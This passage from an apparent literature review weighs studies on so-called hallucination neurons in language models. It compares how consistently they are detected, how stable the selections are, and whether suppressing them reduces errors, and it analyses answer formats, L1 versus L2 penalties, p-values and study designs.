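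Vaddi and Vaddi infer that different kinds of knowledge involve different hallucination neurons, but the domains also differ in the form of the answer. Trivia questions take free text, legal and science questions are multiple choice, the financial task is to label a sentence's sentiment, and the moral and code tasks each have two possible answers. Transfer was best between law and science (0.70 and 0.72), the two multiple-choice sets. They suggest these subjects share a style of reasoning, but a shared answer format would also explain the result.

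Answer format could also explain why some classifiers did much worse than chance. In one model, a classifier trained on code scored 0.21 on moral questions. If the model's mistakes on code are mostly wrong "yes" answers, the classifier could learn to treat an upcoming "yes" as an error. It would then score below chance on moral questions if the mistakes there are mostly wrong "no" answers.

To test causality, Vaddi and Vaddi scaled the selected neurons in three of the models on 200 held-out questions per domain. Setting the neurons to zero raised the hallucination rate by 0.19 percentage points (p = 0.316), and tripling them lowered it by 0.06 percentage points. Scaling random neurons had an effect of about zero at every scale.

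A p-value of 0.316 implies a standard error of about 0.0019, which puts the average effect of zeroing between roughly −0.2 and +0.6 percentage points. Zeroing could still have larger effects in single domains. For instance, an effect of 2.4 points on trivia alone would add only 0.4 points to the average over six domains.

The paper also warns, based on the classifiers that did worse than chance, that suppressing neurons selected in one domain may increase hallucination in another. When Vaddi and Vaddi zeroed neurons across domains, the hallucination rate changed by only 0.0001.

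### Stand-ins from correlated groups

In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) asked whether other neurons could have been selected instead. They repeated the selection on Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical model from the same family, using TriviaQA, BioASQ and NQ-Open. L1 selection kept 2 to 9 neurons, with AUROCs from 0.61 to 0.97.

Detection therefore replicates, but the paper compares different quantities when it states that its result exceeds the original. It subtracts 0.5 from its AUROCs, while the original figures are gains in accuracy over random neurons. A closer comparison uses the balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of the paper's TriviaQA classifier for Gemma 3 4B, which was 71 percent on TriviaQA, 78 on BioASQ and 65 on NQ-Open. Gao and colleagues reported 77, 71 and 71 percent for the same model.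 The test sets were not identical, so small differences mean little.

Cavus and colleagues then applied five diagnostics.

**Correlation.** For each selected neuron, they looked for the most strongly correlated neuron that the method had not selected. In Gemma, 19 of 22 selected neurons had a match with a correlation above 0.7 in absolute value, and the highest was 0.97. Two neurons with a correlation of 0.7 share about half of their variance, so not every match is a full substitute.

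**Stability.** They repeated the selection on five random resamples of the training data and measured the overlap between the selected sets with the Jaccard index. This is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one, so two sets of nine with six in common have an index of 6/12 = 0.5. The average index was 0.47 on TriviaQA, 0.69 on BioASQ and 0.45 on NQ-Open. Vaddi and Vaddi got a similar value, 0.467, by changing only the random seed.

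Only 0 to 25 percent of the neurons selected with an L1 penalty were also among the largest weights of a second classifier trained with an L2 penalty. The two penalties treat neurons that carry the same signal differently. Suppose two such neurons need a total weight of 1. The L1 penalty |a| + |b| is 1 however the weight is divided between them, so a slight difference in noise can give all of it to one neuron. The L2 penalty a² + b² is 1 if one neuron has all the weight and 0.5 if they share it equally. L2 therefore spreads the weight across a large group of near-copies, and the neuron that L1 picks from the group gets only a small L2 weight.

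**Intervention.** They compared suppressing the selected neurons with suppressing random neurons from the same layers.

In Gemma, four neurons were selected for both TriviaQA and BioASQ, compared with 0.0002 expected by chance. TriviaQA and NQ-Open shared one neuron, and BioASQ and NQ-Open shared none. One neuron in layer 16 was selected for both TriviaQA and BioASQ in Gemma and for BioASQ in MedGemma, so it is a natural candidate for a separate test.

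The classifiers transferred better than the lists of neurons. All six transfers between datasets had AUROCs above chance, from 0.63 to 0.87, even where the two selections had no neuron in common. This is consistent with many neurons carrying the signal and each selection including a few of them. The AUROCs are also higher than the 0.563 in Vaddi and Vaddi's study, perhaps because all three datasets here ask for short free-text answers.

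Vankadaru and colleagues report an even clearer case of interchangeable neurons. They ranked the neurons by part of each activation and again by the full contribution score. Probes based on the two measures had nearly equal AUROCs, but the two top-50 lists shared only one to four neurons.

### Suppression that lowers accuracy

The intervention gave the following accuracies on 500 questions, averaged over five runs:

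| Model and questions | Intact | Neurons set to zero | Neurons doubled | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 49.6% | 47.2% | 49.0% | 48.2% |
| MedGemma 4B, BioASQ | 48.6% | 47.7% | 46.7% | 50.4% |

Suppressing the neurons significantly lowered accuracy in both cases (p < 0.001 and p = 0.026), and random neurons did not reproduce the change. Cavus and colleagues take this as confirmation of the original causal claim. But if the neurons produced hallucinations, suppressing them should have raised accuracy. Doubling them also lowered accuracy.

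The p-values come from comparing suppression with the intact model. The paper reports no test against the random neurons, and the difference from them on TriviaQA is only one percentage point. The drop of 0.9 points on BioASQ is four or five questions out of 500, too few for a p-value of 0.026, so the test probably pooled the five runs. If the runs used the same questions, their results are not independent and the p-values are too small.

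Cavus and colleagues counted refusals as wrong answers, so their result could still fit the original claim. If suppression makes the model decline more questions, it will decline some that it would have answered correctly. Declining 12 of these in a set of 500 would lower accuracy by 2.4 points without adding any false statements. Separate counts of right, wrong and declined answers would show whether this happened. The paper also did not test the model's general abilities after the intervention, so broader damage to the model is another possible cause.

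### How far the designs explain the conflict

| Study | Models | Neurons changed | Behaviour measured | Control for the intervention | Sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Six, 4B to 70B | 0.01 to 0.35 per thousand | Four kinds of compliance | None described | 390 harmful requests; other sizes not stated |
| Vaddi and Vaddi | Three, 3B to 8B | Fewer than 1 per thousand | Errors in six domains | Random neurons | 200 questions per domain |
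| Cavus and colleagues | Two, 4B | 9 and 7 | Accuracy on trivia and biomedicine | Random neurons from the same layers | 500 questions, five runs |
| Vankadaru and colleagues | Four, 7B to 8B | High-scoring neurons in one layer | Accuracy on medical questions | Random neurons, unrelated directions | A fifth of each dataset, about 170 to 2,000 questions |
| Derogar Odolou and colleagues | Three, 7B to 8B | None | Detection only | No intervention | 817 and 10,000 test questions |

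The studies differ most in the behaviour they measured. Gao and colleagues measured compliance, while the other three intervention studies measured errors or accuracy. A neuron could make a model more willing to answer without changing which answer it gives. Scaling that neuron would then change how the model responds to false premises and harmful requests but hardly change its multiple-choice score. None of the later studies repeated the four compliance tests, so they neither confirm nor refute the original causal result.

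The penalty strength may also contribute to the difference in results. Gao and colleagues chose a penalty that favored neurons whose suppression left TriviaQA performance intact. Cavus and colleagues used a fixed penalty, and Vaddi and Vaddi chose theirs based on detection alone. The original procedure therefore selects against the kind of drop in trivia accuracy that Cavus and colleagues found.

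The studies that measured accuracy conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Vaddi and Vaddi found slightly more errors after suppression, as did Cavus and colleagues, and a drop in accuracy confined to trivia would fit within the uncertainty of the six-domain average. Vankadaru and colleagues found that steering selected neurons changed the output by 0.012 and steering random ones changed it by 0.008. The interval for the difference, from −0.0002 to 0.0096, barely includes zero. After correction for multiple tests, none of their 16 combinations of model and dataset showed a significant advantage over the controls, though several had fewer than 50 hallucinations. All three results are compatible with a small effect on accuracy specific to these neurons, but none shows that suppressing them makes answers more reliable.

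Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) report a positive result on a narrower task in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*. They asked models to recall academic references and checked the author, title, year, venue and identifier separately. Probes for one field had AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.92 on that field but were near chance on the others, at 0.46 to 0.59. They therefore selected separate neurons for each field in Qwen2.5 32B. To avoid arbitrary choices among correlated neurons, they combined the L1 and L2 penalties and used stability selection, which keeps only neurons that are chosen repeatedly across resamples. Suppressing these neurons made the references more accurate, amplifying them had the opposite effect, and ablating random neurons did not help. The larger model, the more stable selection and the narrower kind of error could each explain why this intervention worked when the others did not.

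None of these interventions show whether the selected neurons matter more than their close correlates. As a control, Cavus and colleagues propose suppressing an equal number of the unselected neurons that correlate most strongly with the selected ones, but they did not run it. If the effect is the same, the selected neurons are interchangeable with their correlates, and suppressing whole correlated groups would be a better test of necessity.
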